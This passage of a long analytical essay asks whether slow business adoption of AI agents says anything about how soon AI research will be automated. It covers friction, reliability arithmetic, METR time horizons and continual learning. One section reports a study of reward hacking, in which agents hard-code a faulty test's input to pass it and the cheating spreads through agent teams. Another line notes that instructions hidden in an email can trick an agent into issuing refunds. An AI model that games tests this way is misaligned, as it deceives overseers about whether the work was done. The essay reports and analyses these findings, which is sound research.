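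p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

where p is the starting probability, a is the chance of slow uptake if automation is near, and b is the chance of slow uptake if it isn't.

If friction explains slow uptake, then slow uptake is nearly as likely when research is about to be automated (probability a) as when it is not (probability b), because privacy law and old software would hold agents back in either case. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.9, observing slow uptake lowers a 50% forecast of imminent automation only to 47%.

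If adoption is slow because agents lack abilities, a is much lower, because agents within three years of automating research would presumably have gained many of those abilities already, and firms would be giving them more to do. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.9, the forecast drops to 25%.

Someone who initially gave the two explanations equal credence would average the two values of a to get 0.55, and would end up at 38%.

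| Explanation of slow uptake | a (automation near) | b (automation not near) | Forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0.8 | 0.9 | 47% |
| Missing ability | 0.3 | 0.9 | 25% |
| Equal credence in each | 0.55 | 0.9 | 38% |

The last figure is slightly above the midpoint of the other two because slow uptake is more likely if friction is the explanation. Observing slow uptake therefore raises the probability of that explanation from 50% to about 59%.

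With the same numbers, fast uptake would change the forecast much more than slow uptake would. Its probability is 0.45 if automation is near and 0.1 if it isn't, so seeing it would raise the forecast from 50% to 82%. The change is larger because fast uptake was the less likely result. This fits with *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025), in which Steve Newman lists widespread adoption of agents as one of the signs that would point to a short timeline.

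The result in this example depends mostly on the 0.3, which is based on the assumption that research needs the abilities agents lack elsewhere. Suppose an insurer drops its agents because they are bad at calming angry customers on the phone. The agents lack an ability, but one that hardly matters to a laboratory, so *a* should go back up to nearly 0.9 and the forecast should barely move. The shared-requirements reply works only if the missing abilities are ones research also needs, such as reliability, memory or judgment.

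All of this also assumes that the forecaster has no better evidence. Adoption by insurers is a clue to what agents can do, which is in turn a clue to whether they can do research. If an auditor in a laboratory recorded which research tasks agents finished without help, the audit would already contain most of the information in the insurers' experience. Given the audit's result, slow uptake would be about equally likely whether or not automation was near, so a and b would be close together and slow uptake would barely change the forecast.

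No such complete audit exists. Laboratories publish some measurements, but they test their own agents on tasks they choose, and a test lasting a few hours can miss a weakness that appears after three weeks of work. Adoption by thousands of firms spending their own money is a crude test of agents, but the developers do not run it. Adoption is therefore still somewhat useful as a check, and should become less so as direct measurements become more complete and independent.

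### Is it ability or friction?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI has produced little economic value outside coding mostly because the models lack the necessary capabilities (Patel, 2025). He dismisses the common explanation, that new technology takes a long time to spread, as "cope".

Patel argues that an AI that was really like a human worker would be easier to bring into a company than a person. It could read all of the company's messages and documents within minutes and pick up whatever the company's other AI workers had learned. Hiring people is also risky, since it is hard to tell good candidates from bad ones and a mistake is expensive. A firm could avoid that risk by starting another copy of an AI that had already done the job well. Companies hire people all the time despite these difficulties, so Patel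 doesn't see why they would hesitate to use such an AI.

Patel also quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants manage to integrate into an economy immediately. Byrnes argues that however they do it, AGI (AI that can do what people can do) will be able to do it too.

The argument that AI as capable as a skilled immigrant would spread quickly is a good reason not to expect human-level AI to sit unused for decades. It is less informative about the present. AI's slow spread would imply that today's agents aren't that capable, but almost nobody thinks they are. The disagreement is about how far short they fall and whether they fall short in ways that matter for research. An agent could be a year away from replacing a research engineer and still be a poor choice for a law firm.

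The comparison also leaves out how much of the economy is built around hiring people. An immigrant engineer can sign a contract, be held responsible for negligence and carry a professional qualification, and her manager knows roughly what mistakes to expect from her. Immigrants also face many obstacles when these arrangements don't fit them. A foreign doctor may spend years requalifying even though her medical skills haven't declined.

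Liability is probably the clearest example of friction slowing adoption. An accountancy firm is responsible for a false tax return whether a junior employee or an agent prepared it. The firm has long experience of training, checking and insuring junior employees and hardly any with agents, so it may reasonably decide not to let agents prepare tax returns even if both make the same number of mistakes.

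Reorganisation is slower still. The management scholar Kristina McElheran told MIT Sloan that the biggest barriers to AI adoption may be inertia and adjustment costs, as they were for the internet, word processors and double-entry bookkeeping. If a firm changes one part of a system, the other parts have to keep up or "things start to come unglued". For example, an agent that drafts contracts in a minute saves little time if each contract then waits a week for a partner to read it.

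Companies also complain about security. *Most organisations face data trust barrier to AI, Denodo study finds* (Martin, 2026) describes a survey of 850 executives in which 67% of organisations struggled with data security and access controls for AI. Denodo sells data management software, so it has an interest in finding this problem, but the problem is plausible. If an agent reads customers' emails and can issue refunds, a customer could try to get a refund by hiding instructions to the agent in an email.

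In this last example, friction is hard to separate from missing ability. The rule against letting the agent handle refunds looks like friction, but the firm has it because the agent cannot reliably recognise a trick. Newman expects that agents will have to get much better at resisting trickery and scams before they are widely adopted. Likewise, a firm has to reorganise less if an agent can adapt to the job as a new employee would. Newman therefore treats legal barriers and entrenched interests as compatible with fast progress towards AGI, but says that slow adoption due to inertia might be a sign that AI is still not very flexible.

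So some of what people call friction belongs in the missing-ability row of the table. One can test this by imagining a much more capable agent and asking whether the obstacle would remain. A law that requires a human signature would remain, but most of the work of writing special instructions and checking every output would disappear.

If bureaucracy were the main obstacle to adopting AI, large firms and heavily regulated industries should be behind. Instead the largest firms are ahead, and 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in early October, compared with 24.6% of all firms, according to Kent Applied's table. Rules have therefore not kept AI out of large firms or health care, but this is weaker evidence against bureaucracy as the main obstacle than it looks. A company with thousands of employees has many more chances for someone to use AI somewhere, and a clinic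 can let staff summarise documents with a chatbot while forbidding agents to touch patient records.

The executives' 1.5 hours a week are harder to explain by friction. They had access to AI, used it regularly and could usually have decided to use it more. Bonney and colleagues also found that workers sometimes use AI even when their firm has not formally adopted it. People who have got past the formal obstacles and still use a tool only a little probably don't find it useful for most of what they do. Habit could explain part of the low use, and so could the fact that much executive work is talking to other people.

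One result points the other way. In a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, summarised by TechInformed, just over 20% of firms expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. If AI's ability were the main limit on adoption, a strong new model might occasionally push adoption well above what firms expected. Steady growth that managers can predict seems better explained by budgets and planning. But any smooth average is easy to predict, and firms may just have extended the trend, so this result deserves little weight.

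A single company can have programmers who use agents all day and an accounts department that doesn't use them at all, even though both departments have the same lawyers and security team. This suggests that agents are better at programming than at accounting, although programmers are also unusually able to install and repair their own tools, and software can often be tested before it does any harm.

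In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), Daniel Paleka offers a third explanation for the lead in coding. Paleka argues that every serious laboratory wants above all to automate AI research, and that the industry is too small to have many priorities. So in 2025 almost all competent agents were coding agents. Agents were bad at other work, but on this view that is uninformative, because the laboratories had not yet tried very hard to make them good at it. Paleka expects automation to advance fairly steadily in AI research and then to arrive abruptly in other professions once laboratories turn to them.

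Patel's essay contains a good reply. Laboratories have been paying a supply chain of companies to build environments in which AI models practice using web browsers or building financial models in Excel. Automating a top AI researcher doesn't require a consultant's skill with slides. Patel infers that if laboratories train such skills one at a time, they must expect their models to remain bad at learning them on the job. Paleka allows that laboratories might do this kind of work to raise money, so the spending is not conclusive. But the longer laboratories train agents for office work, the less neglect can explain why those agents perform poorly. If they remain poor despite the training, the cause is more likely to be one that also affects the automation of research.

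Missing ability is therefore probably a bigger reason than friction that firms delegate so little outside programming, while friction matters more for deep changes such as removing a human approval step. In the worked example, someone who gave missing ability two thirds of the credence would lower their forecast from 50% to 34%. Someone who accepts Paleka's explanation should lower it by much less.

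### How much friction laboratories face

Premise 2 of the laboratory argument is that laboratories can use agents for their own research without the friction that other firms face. Much of that friction does disappear. A laboratory doesn't have to buy its own model, negotiate a contract with the supplier or send confidential files to another company. It can start using a model months before customers get access. Its staff can write the software that connects an agent to their systems, and when the agent fails, the people who can retrain it may work in the same building.

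Paleka adds reasons why laboratories have unusual control over their own automation. They know what slows their work and can train models to help with it. They can record what their researchers do at the keyboard and train models to imitate it. Management can redirect people and computing power to the problem without asking anyone outside the laboratory, and any gain in productivity helps with the next attempt. A hospital that wants a better agent for writing discharge letters mostly has to wait for somebody else to build it.

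AI companies still face some friction in using agents. In the comments where Cotra and Kokotajlo discussed assistants, another participant doubted that AI company employees were especially experienced with agents. He said most of them worked on something other than getting the most out of current models, and the companies were less willing than he was to let agents run freely on their machines. Kokotajlo suggested that heavy use of AI for coding at the leading companies was a sign that automated research was roughly on schedule, but Cotra had the impression that some of her friends were getting much more out of coding agents than the giant AI companies were.

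Those remarks are almost two years old, and agents have since become part of the daily work at companies such as OpenAI, but the reasons for caution remain. A laboratory's code and model weights are among the most valuable secrets in the industry, so it has to limit what an agent can read and where the agent can send it. Its computers are expensive and shared, so an agent that wrongly restarts a large training run, or fills a cluster with a pointless experiment, can waste more money than most office workers could lose by mistake. Laboratories will want people to check such actions, just as banks want people to check payments.

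Premise 2 is right only if it means that laboratories face much less friction, rather than none. Because laboratories face fewer outside obstacles, supporters of the laboratory argument should accept that a laboratory's own use of agents is better evidence of what agents can do than anyone else's. An insurer may barely use agents because its legal department makes adoption difficult. But if AI researchers with free access to the newest models barely used them, the obvious explanation would be that the models weren't capable enough, and the 25% in the worked example would be closer to the right answer than the 47%.

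Low friction alone is not enough to make AI research accelerate sharply. In Newman's slow scenario, the leading laboratories do everything they can to speed up their own work and face few internal barriers to using AI tools. But the people looking for the next breakthrough work only about twice as fast, because AI handles the well-defined parts of their work and leaves them the rest. By 2035, AI has not transformed the world.

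## Whether research can be done by unreliable agents

Premise 3 of the laboratory argument is that agents will soon be able to do AI research even if they still fail at many other jobs. This could be true because failed attempts matter less in research. An agent that gets a task right one time in four is useless to a travel agency, but it might be useful to a researcher who can easily tell which attempt worked.

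### Reliability and peak ability

A model's peak ability is the hardest task it can do given enough attempts, and its reliability is how consistently it does the tasks it can do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) takes a broader definition of reliability from safety engineering that also covers how well a system handles unusual conditions, whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures do. Better capability does not automatically improve any of these.

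*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured the gap between models' peak ability and their consistency on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google team gave 18 models 544 questions, in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They scored 100% when one correct answer out of four was enough, but averaged 85.8% when all four had to be correct. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4% by that stricter measure, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

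Most of that drop is arithmetic, since four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be right will all be right only 89% of the time. The exam is also harder for models than a random set of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built each group around a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters more to an agent clicking through a booking website than to one writing training code. The questions involve no tools or long tasks, so the exam is only indirect evidence about agents. But it shows that models from the generation that made progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, still make occasional mistakes on simple questions.

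### How errors add up

Occasional mistakes matter much more in long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps that all have to be right, and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

A checker, such as an automatic test or a second model, can make the work more reliable without improving the agent itself. If the checker catches nine errors in ten and the agent redoes any step that fails the check, the rate of unnoticed errors falls from one step in a hundred to about one in a thousand. The chance of completing 100 steps without an unnoticed error is then about 90% (0.999¹⁰⁰).

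Even an agent that usually fails can be useful if its work is checked. If an agent completes a whole task 25% of the time, and a perfect checker recognises success, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − 0.75ⁿ, which is 58% for three tries and 90% for eight.

If the checker is slightly worse, many of the results it accepts can be wrong. Suppose it accepts every correct attempt but also one wrong attempt in ten. Each try then has a 25% chance of producing a correct result that passes and a 7.5% chance of producing a wrong one that passes, so about 23% of accepted results are wrong. Allowing more tries doesn't lower this share, because the process stops at the first result that passes. If the checker accepts half of the wrong attempts, 60% of accepted results are wrong.

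Retries also help only if failure is partly due to luck. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that it often isn't. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each try had been an independent coin toss, eight tries would almost certainly have included a success. With these results, even unlimited retries would not take the agent much past two thirds of the tasks.

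### Why laboratories can afford failures

The laboratory side can use this arithmetic to argue that agents don't have to be reliable to do research, because much AI research is easy to test. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), for example, participants had eight hours to work with an AI model on making a fine-tuning script run faster. Checking whether a change worked only requires timing the script and testing the model it produces. An agent could try fifty changes overnight, and if three helped, the other 47 would have wasted only computing power.

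The failures are also contained. If an agent breaks its own copy of the code, a researcher can delete the copy, and nobody outside the company is affected.

By contrast, when an agent books a flight for the wrong day, pays the wrong supplier or cites a non-existent case in a legal filing, the mistake reaches an airline, a business or a court, possibly before anyone has noticed it. Someone outside the firm then has to cooperate to undo it. The agent can't book eight flights and keep the best one. A lawyer could check each filing before it goes out, but checking every citation and argument might take nearly as long as writing the document.

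An agent with a given error rate could therefore be valuable in a laboratory but a liability in a law firm. If so, the law firm's refusal to use it would be weak evidence of how soon research will be automated. This is a better reply to the objection about missing personal assistants than asserting that research is different, because it identifies a difference that people can check task by task.

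### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measurements show how much the required level of reliability matters. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR estimates how long each one takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to do them. An agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the time at which it is 80%. Neither horizon measures how long the agent can work alone, since agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete.

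GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. If GPT-5's curve kept its shape for tasks that short, its 99% horizon would be about half a minute.

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and explains that the model could already do nearly all of METR's tasks. Many of the human times for long tasks were also guesses. When METR enlarged the set in January, it acknowledged that it had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

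METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and used much longer tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) projected that agents would manage a wide range of week-long tasks in two to four years if the trend continued. Agents took 20 months to reach that length on tasks with a clear right answer.

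The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

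Which horizon matters depends on the work. The 50% horizon is a reasonable guide where a failed attempt wastes little and is easy to spot. Where each failure wastes a lot, even the 80% horizon overstates the length of task agents can be relied on to do. METR has found very similar trends at the two levels and expects the same at higher ones. If so, the 80% horizon follows the 50% horizon with a delay. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is about twelve times its 80% horizon, so at one doubling every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon would take about 13 months to reach that length. It could take longer, because between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 the 50% horizon grew about fivefold while the 80% horizon only a little more than doubled. But the error bars are so wide that this difference might be noise.

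Both horizons could still greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Ramez Naam (2026) compared figures extrapolated from METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's records of the work their own staff give to agents. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment by Naam, and 9 minutes at Google, which implies extrapolated horizons of roughly nine hours and six hours.

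Naam's comparison isn't like-for-like, because the extrapolated horizons are estimates from general benchmark scores and staff may give agents an unusual selection of tasks. But OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. We should expect this, because METR's tasks are self-contained, precisely specified and automatically scored, while real work depends on knowing the project and often has no clear criterion of success. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges their work as a whole instead of running a test on it.

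### When checking is slow or misleading

Some research results are expensive to test. For instance, a training recipe that improves a small model doesn't always improve a large one, and the only conclusive test is a full run on the large model. No laboratory will pay for eight such runs to find the one recipe that works.

Laboratories therefore have to rely on smaller tests, which are imperfect. Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes, of which 50 would help a large model, and a small-scale test passes all 50 but also one in ten of the rest. Then 145 changes pass, and about two thirds of them are useless. Making proposals easier to produce gives the laboratory more candidates to test at full scale, or to choose between by judgment, without improving this ratio.

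A bug can also pass the tests or even improve the score. If an agent accidentally lets some test questions into the training data, the model will score higher on the test and the agent's change will look like a success. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected about half of the code changes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, because of poor quality or broken conventions. Rejected changes may still work, but a laboratory that accepted thousands of them would gradually make its shared code harder to work on, for agents as well as people.

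Tests that are easy to run can be used to train models as well as check their work, so agents may improve fastest on the tasks where reliability matters least. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics. Reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is vaguely defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

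### Cheating and how it spreads

An agent may also deliberately pass a test without doing the task, by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is worse than a random error for a laboratory that relies on retries, because every retry gives the agent another chance to find the flaw.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this behaviour in teams, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. Agents were told not to tamper with the tests or write code that treated test inputs as special cases, and to stop and explain why if the task was impossible. Honest agents reported the faulty test or submitted correct code that failed it. Cheating agents typically wrote code that recognised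 the faulty test's input and returned the wrong answer needed to pass. A program flagged likely cheats, and language models checked the flagged code without knowing which version of the experiment it came from.

Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they worked in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when their instructions included that sentence, and 4 of 68 team agents cheated when theirs did not.

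Of the agents who saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Many agents still cheated when the cheat they saw had been rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 (34%) went on to cheat.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share of cheating agents reached only 12%. In smaller teams, however, 82% of agents cheated after a warning if the record already contained an accepted cheat.

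Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%), but this difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Models also differed widely. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

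These results undermine the assumption of independent errors in the calculations above. If one agent's cheat makes the next agent more likely to cheat, agreement among sixteen agents is much weaker evidence than sixteen separate confirmations. The reviewer experiment is somewhat reassuring, because a laboratory with such a good reviewer would lose time to cheating but would accept few false results. But test questions hidden in a huge set of training data are harder to spot than code that names a test's input, which anyone who reads the code can easily see.

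Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and honest work could never pass. Honest work sometimes can't succeed in research either, though it can in most programming. Ideas that don't work are common in research, and an agent that has to raise a benchmark score using one is in much the same position.

### Which research tasks tolerate unreliable agents

How reliable an agent has to be depends on how hard its results are to check and what happens if a check misses an error. The ratings below are rough judgments about some typical AI research tasks.

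| Task | Available check | Tolerance for unreliable agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a training script | Time it and test the resulting model | High |
| Build practice environments for training | Run models in them and inspect a sample | Fairly high, unless flaws teach models to cheat |
| Run and analyse a small experiment | Repeat it and read the code | Medium, since a subtle bug can survive repetition |
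| Change code that many projects share | Automatic tests and careful review | Medium to low |
| Look after a large training run | Mostly whether the run stays healthy | Low, because a mistake can waste weeks of computing |
| Decide which recipe gets a large run | The large run itself | Very low |

Agents can attempt the tasks near the top a huge number of times, so even those with a 50% success rate can already speed up that work considerably. But the research cycle also includes deciding what to run at full scale and keeping the run going, and agents would need much of the reliability that a bank or law firm demands to do that.

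How much a failed trial of agents in another industry shows about research therefore depends on the degree of automation being forecast. If an insurer drops its agents because they mishandle one claim in fifty, that is hardly evidence against agents optimising training scripts by the thousand, but it is much better evidence that nobody should yet leave agents in sole charge of a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

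## Whether research needs agents that learn on the job

If an agent tries fifty changes overnight and 47 fail, the laboratory has wasted little. But a human researcher would learn something from those failures, while an agent whose memory ends with the session may propose the same changes again the next night. This matters a lot for the shared-requirements reply, because if agents need continual learning (lasting improvement from experience on the job) before they can automate research, their failure to grow into ordinary jobs is a sign that automated research is further off.

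### Four kinds of memory

People use "memory" to mean several things. Suppose an agent spends an afternoon discovering that a lab's data-loading code silently drops the last file in every batch. That discovery could help with later work in four ways.

- The context window is the text a model can take into account at once. The agent can use the discovery for the rest of the session, and then it is gone. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from early 2026, says that one of Google's older models already had a window that held about 25 novels' worth of text.
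- Notes and files last longer. The agent writes the discovery down, and later sessions read it. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same.
- Retraining changes the weights. The laboratory adds a record of the session to its training data, and a later version of the model may know about the bug without reading anything. Training on new material alone tends to erase old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, so developers mix in old material or train a small set of extra weights on top of the frozen ones.
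- Continual learning in the human sense goes further. After a few such bugs, an engineer becomes suspicious of data loaders in general, including ones she has never seen. Nobody has to prepare a lesson for her, and she doesn't forget the rest of her job.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark published in October, puts these in a single formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is whatever the agent stores outside the weights, e is its experience, and U is the process that turns experience into an update. Taking notes changes only s, while retraining changes θ. The benchmark defines continual learning by its results, so an agent that changes only s would qualify if its later work improved and it kept its old abilities. Much of the disagreement is about whether notes can ever be good enough to meet that standard.

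### Patel's case

In a June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, Patel described spending over a hundred hours trying to build AI tools for the show. He rated the models about five out of ten at rewriting transcripts and picking out clips, and they did not improve. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things about what he and the audience liked. Patel concluded that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise.

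Models do improve within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one, its first suggestions were bad, but it began to make good ones after he had rewritten a few paragraphs. It lost this understanding of his style when the session ended. Summaries didn't reliably preserve what a model had learned. Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement it had worked out with Patel when the summary left out the reason for it. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student play once, then giving written notes to a new student who has never touched the instrument.

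In his December essay, Patel describes a dinner where a biologist told him that her work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or just looked like one. An AI researcher there replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel objects that the training would be specific to how one laboratory prepares its slides, and that the biologist's next small task would need another round of training. He argues that human workers are valuable because they can learn all of these tasks without a separate round of training for each.

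Some AI research skills are learned on the job. For example, someone who looks after training runs learns which sudden jumps in a model's error rate will correct themselves and which mean that a machine has failed. How to tell them apart depends on that laboratory's hardware and code.

Patel also criticizes the plan to automate AI research first and leave the automated researchers to solve continual learning. People have been looking for the algorithm behind general intelligence for most of a century, and he considers it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would discover it. He sees the laboratories' spending on training models for office work as a sign that they don't believe in the plan either.

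This last inference is weak, because a company that thinks it has a 50% chance of building an automated researcher by 2028 still needs other products in case it fails. Teaching a skill once in training can also be more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but he thinks most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one company.

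### How big the gap is

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that learning on the job is very useful, but he thought the gap between people and models was one of degree. He guessed that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does to a model. Models are worse at judging their own work reliably, and they learn less from each example. Greenblatt expected both weaknesses to shrink. He also thought most agent failures at the time had other causes, because agents could not match a software engineer who had only three hours, which is too short to learn much on the job.

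Even if models differ from people only in how many examples they need, that difference can determine which research skills they learn. Suppose a person needs ten examples to learn something and a model needs 10,000. A laboratory can automatically produce 10,000 examples of making training scripts faster, but not of predicting which training recipes will work on the largest models, because each of those examples is a full training run. Greenblatt expects AI companies to get around poor learning by building practice environments, using a lot of computing power where feedback is scarce, and copying whatever one model learns to all the others. These methods suit the parts of research where results are easy to check.

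Greenblatt nevertheless expects AI research to be fully automated before AI learns as efficiently as the best people. He estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and in 2025 he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, more than 3,000 times as many. An AI that learned as much as a person from the same amount of computing would therefore become vastly superhuman almost immediately. If he is right, AI doesn't need to learn as efficiently as people do to automate research.

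Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, argues that existing tools could close much of the gap between current agents and workers who learn on the job. Patel could give the model a large collection of his past edits at the start of each session. An agent could record the reason for an improvement in a comment beside the code, then see that comment before making further changes. A company could also fine-tune a model on one job. Mowshowitz points out that many employees cost their employer more than they bring in for years while they train, and almost nobody has invested as much in a single AI worker. *Prosaic Continual Learning* likewise argues that, for most practical purposes, context and notes can replace updating a model's weights.

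How far this works depends on whether people can write down what they have learned. A programmer can explain a code change in a comment, but a written description of a macrophage probably won't teach anyone to recognise one. Patel himself expects text summaries to work better in software engineering than elsewhere, because so much of that work is already text. That supports the laboratory argument, since most engineering in AI research is also software.

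### Building an ability without having it

Perhaps AI researchers that are bad at learning could still design an AI that is good at it. Similarly, Mowshowitz is confident that, with enough work and the right equipment, he could program a robot to play the saxophone almost perfectly without having to play it himself.

Engineers have often built machines that could do things they could not do themselves. The people who built Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have beaten him. The Wright brothers built an aeroplane before either of them could fly one. So Patel's argument fails if it relies on a general rule that builders must already have the ability they are trying to create.

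But the Wright brothers learned on the job. When their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated, they built a wind tunnel, tested about 200 small wings and used the results to design the next glider. Learning is part of doing engineering in a way that playing chess and flying are not. If the brothers had forgotten each day's work overnight, they could still have tested wings, but they would have needed very good notes to make progress.

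A better precedent for Mowshowitz is an antenna that NASA flew on a small satellite in 2006. A program designed it by varying the shapes of antennas, simulating each one and keeping the best for the next round. This worked because a simulation could score every design with little effort. The program itself never got better at designing antennas, and all the progress was in the saved designs. A research project therefore needs memory somewhere, but not necessarily inside each researcher.

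In the early stages of automation, people could hold much of that memory. Commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of human-like learning by the end of 2028, compared with Patel's 2032. He expected superhuman coding agents to speed up research so much that an advance that seemed due in 2032 would arrive within the year. This largely avoids Patel's objection, because human researchers would still learn from experience while the agents did the coding. His argument fails if faster coding does little to speed up the search for new algorithms.

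### Why a laboratory can train on its own work

Patel's objection to training a model on macrophages is about cost, so its strength depends on who is paying. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that training an agent on an organisation's past work costs $1 million a year, and that the improvement is worth $10,000 a year for each person who uses the agent. A biology laboratory with five technicians would lose $950,000 a year, while an AI company with 1,000 researchers would gain $9 million.

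The AI company also has better material for teaching its agents. It controls its models' weights and can keep logs of what its researchers and agents tried and the results. Much of its research uses the same large codebase, so a lesson from one project is often useful in another.

Large organisations also pay less per request to run a privately trained model. A chip has to fetch a model's weights from memory to generate text, but one fetch can serve thousands of requests. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel's August 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to use its chips efficiently. A single user with a private set of weights might need over 100 times as much computing power per request. A laboratory running thousands of agents could avoid this inefficiency. A small firm could avoid it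 only if a small add-on to shared weights met its needs.

The fictional company in *AI 2027* does this, according to Kokotajlo's comment, by fine-tuning its model every week and eventually every day, increasingly on real work. He calls this a "janky unprincipled solution" that later gives way to something better.

Retraining on the logs should help much more with engineering than with decisions about the largest training runs. A large laboratory has huge numbers of records of agents fixing code, but it has made relatively few of those decisions, and it took a long time to learn whether each one was right. Frequent updates also create work, because an updated model may no longer behave as it did in its safety tests, a problem the computer scientist Yejin Choi raised in remarks reported by Transformer.

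An insurer's agents may fail to learn how the company works partly because training a model for one insurer is too expensive. To the extent that this is the cause, an insurer's complaint that its agents don't learn is weak evidence about what agents can learn in an AI lab.

### What agents learned in 2026

Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that 2026 would be the year when continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way", Transformer reports. Google researchers had recently published Nested Learning, a design in which some weights change quickly to absorb new information and others change slowly to protect old knowledge. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought Nested Learning probably just made models forget a little less. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram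 Javed*, though he has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. The agents in this year's main tests still had frozen weights and relied on long contexts and notes.

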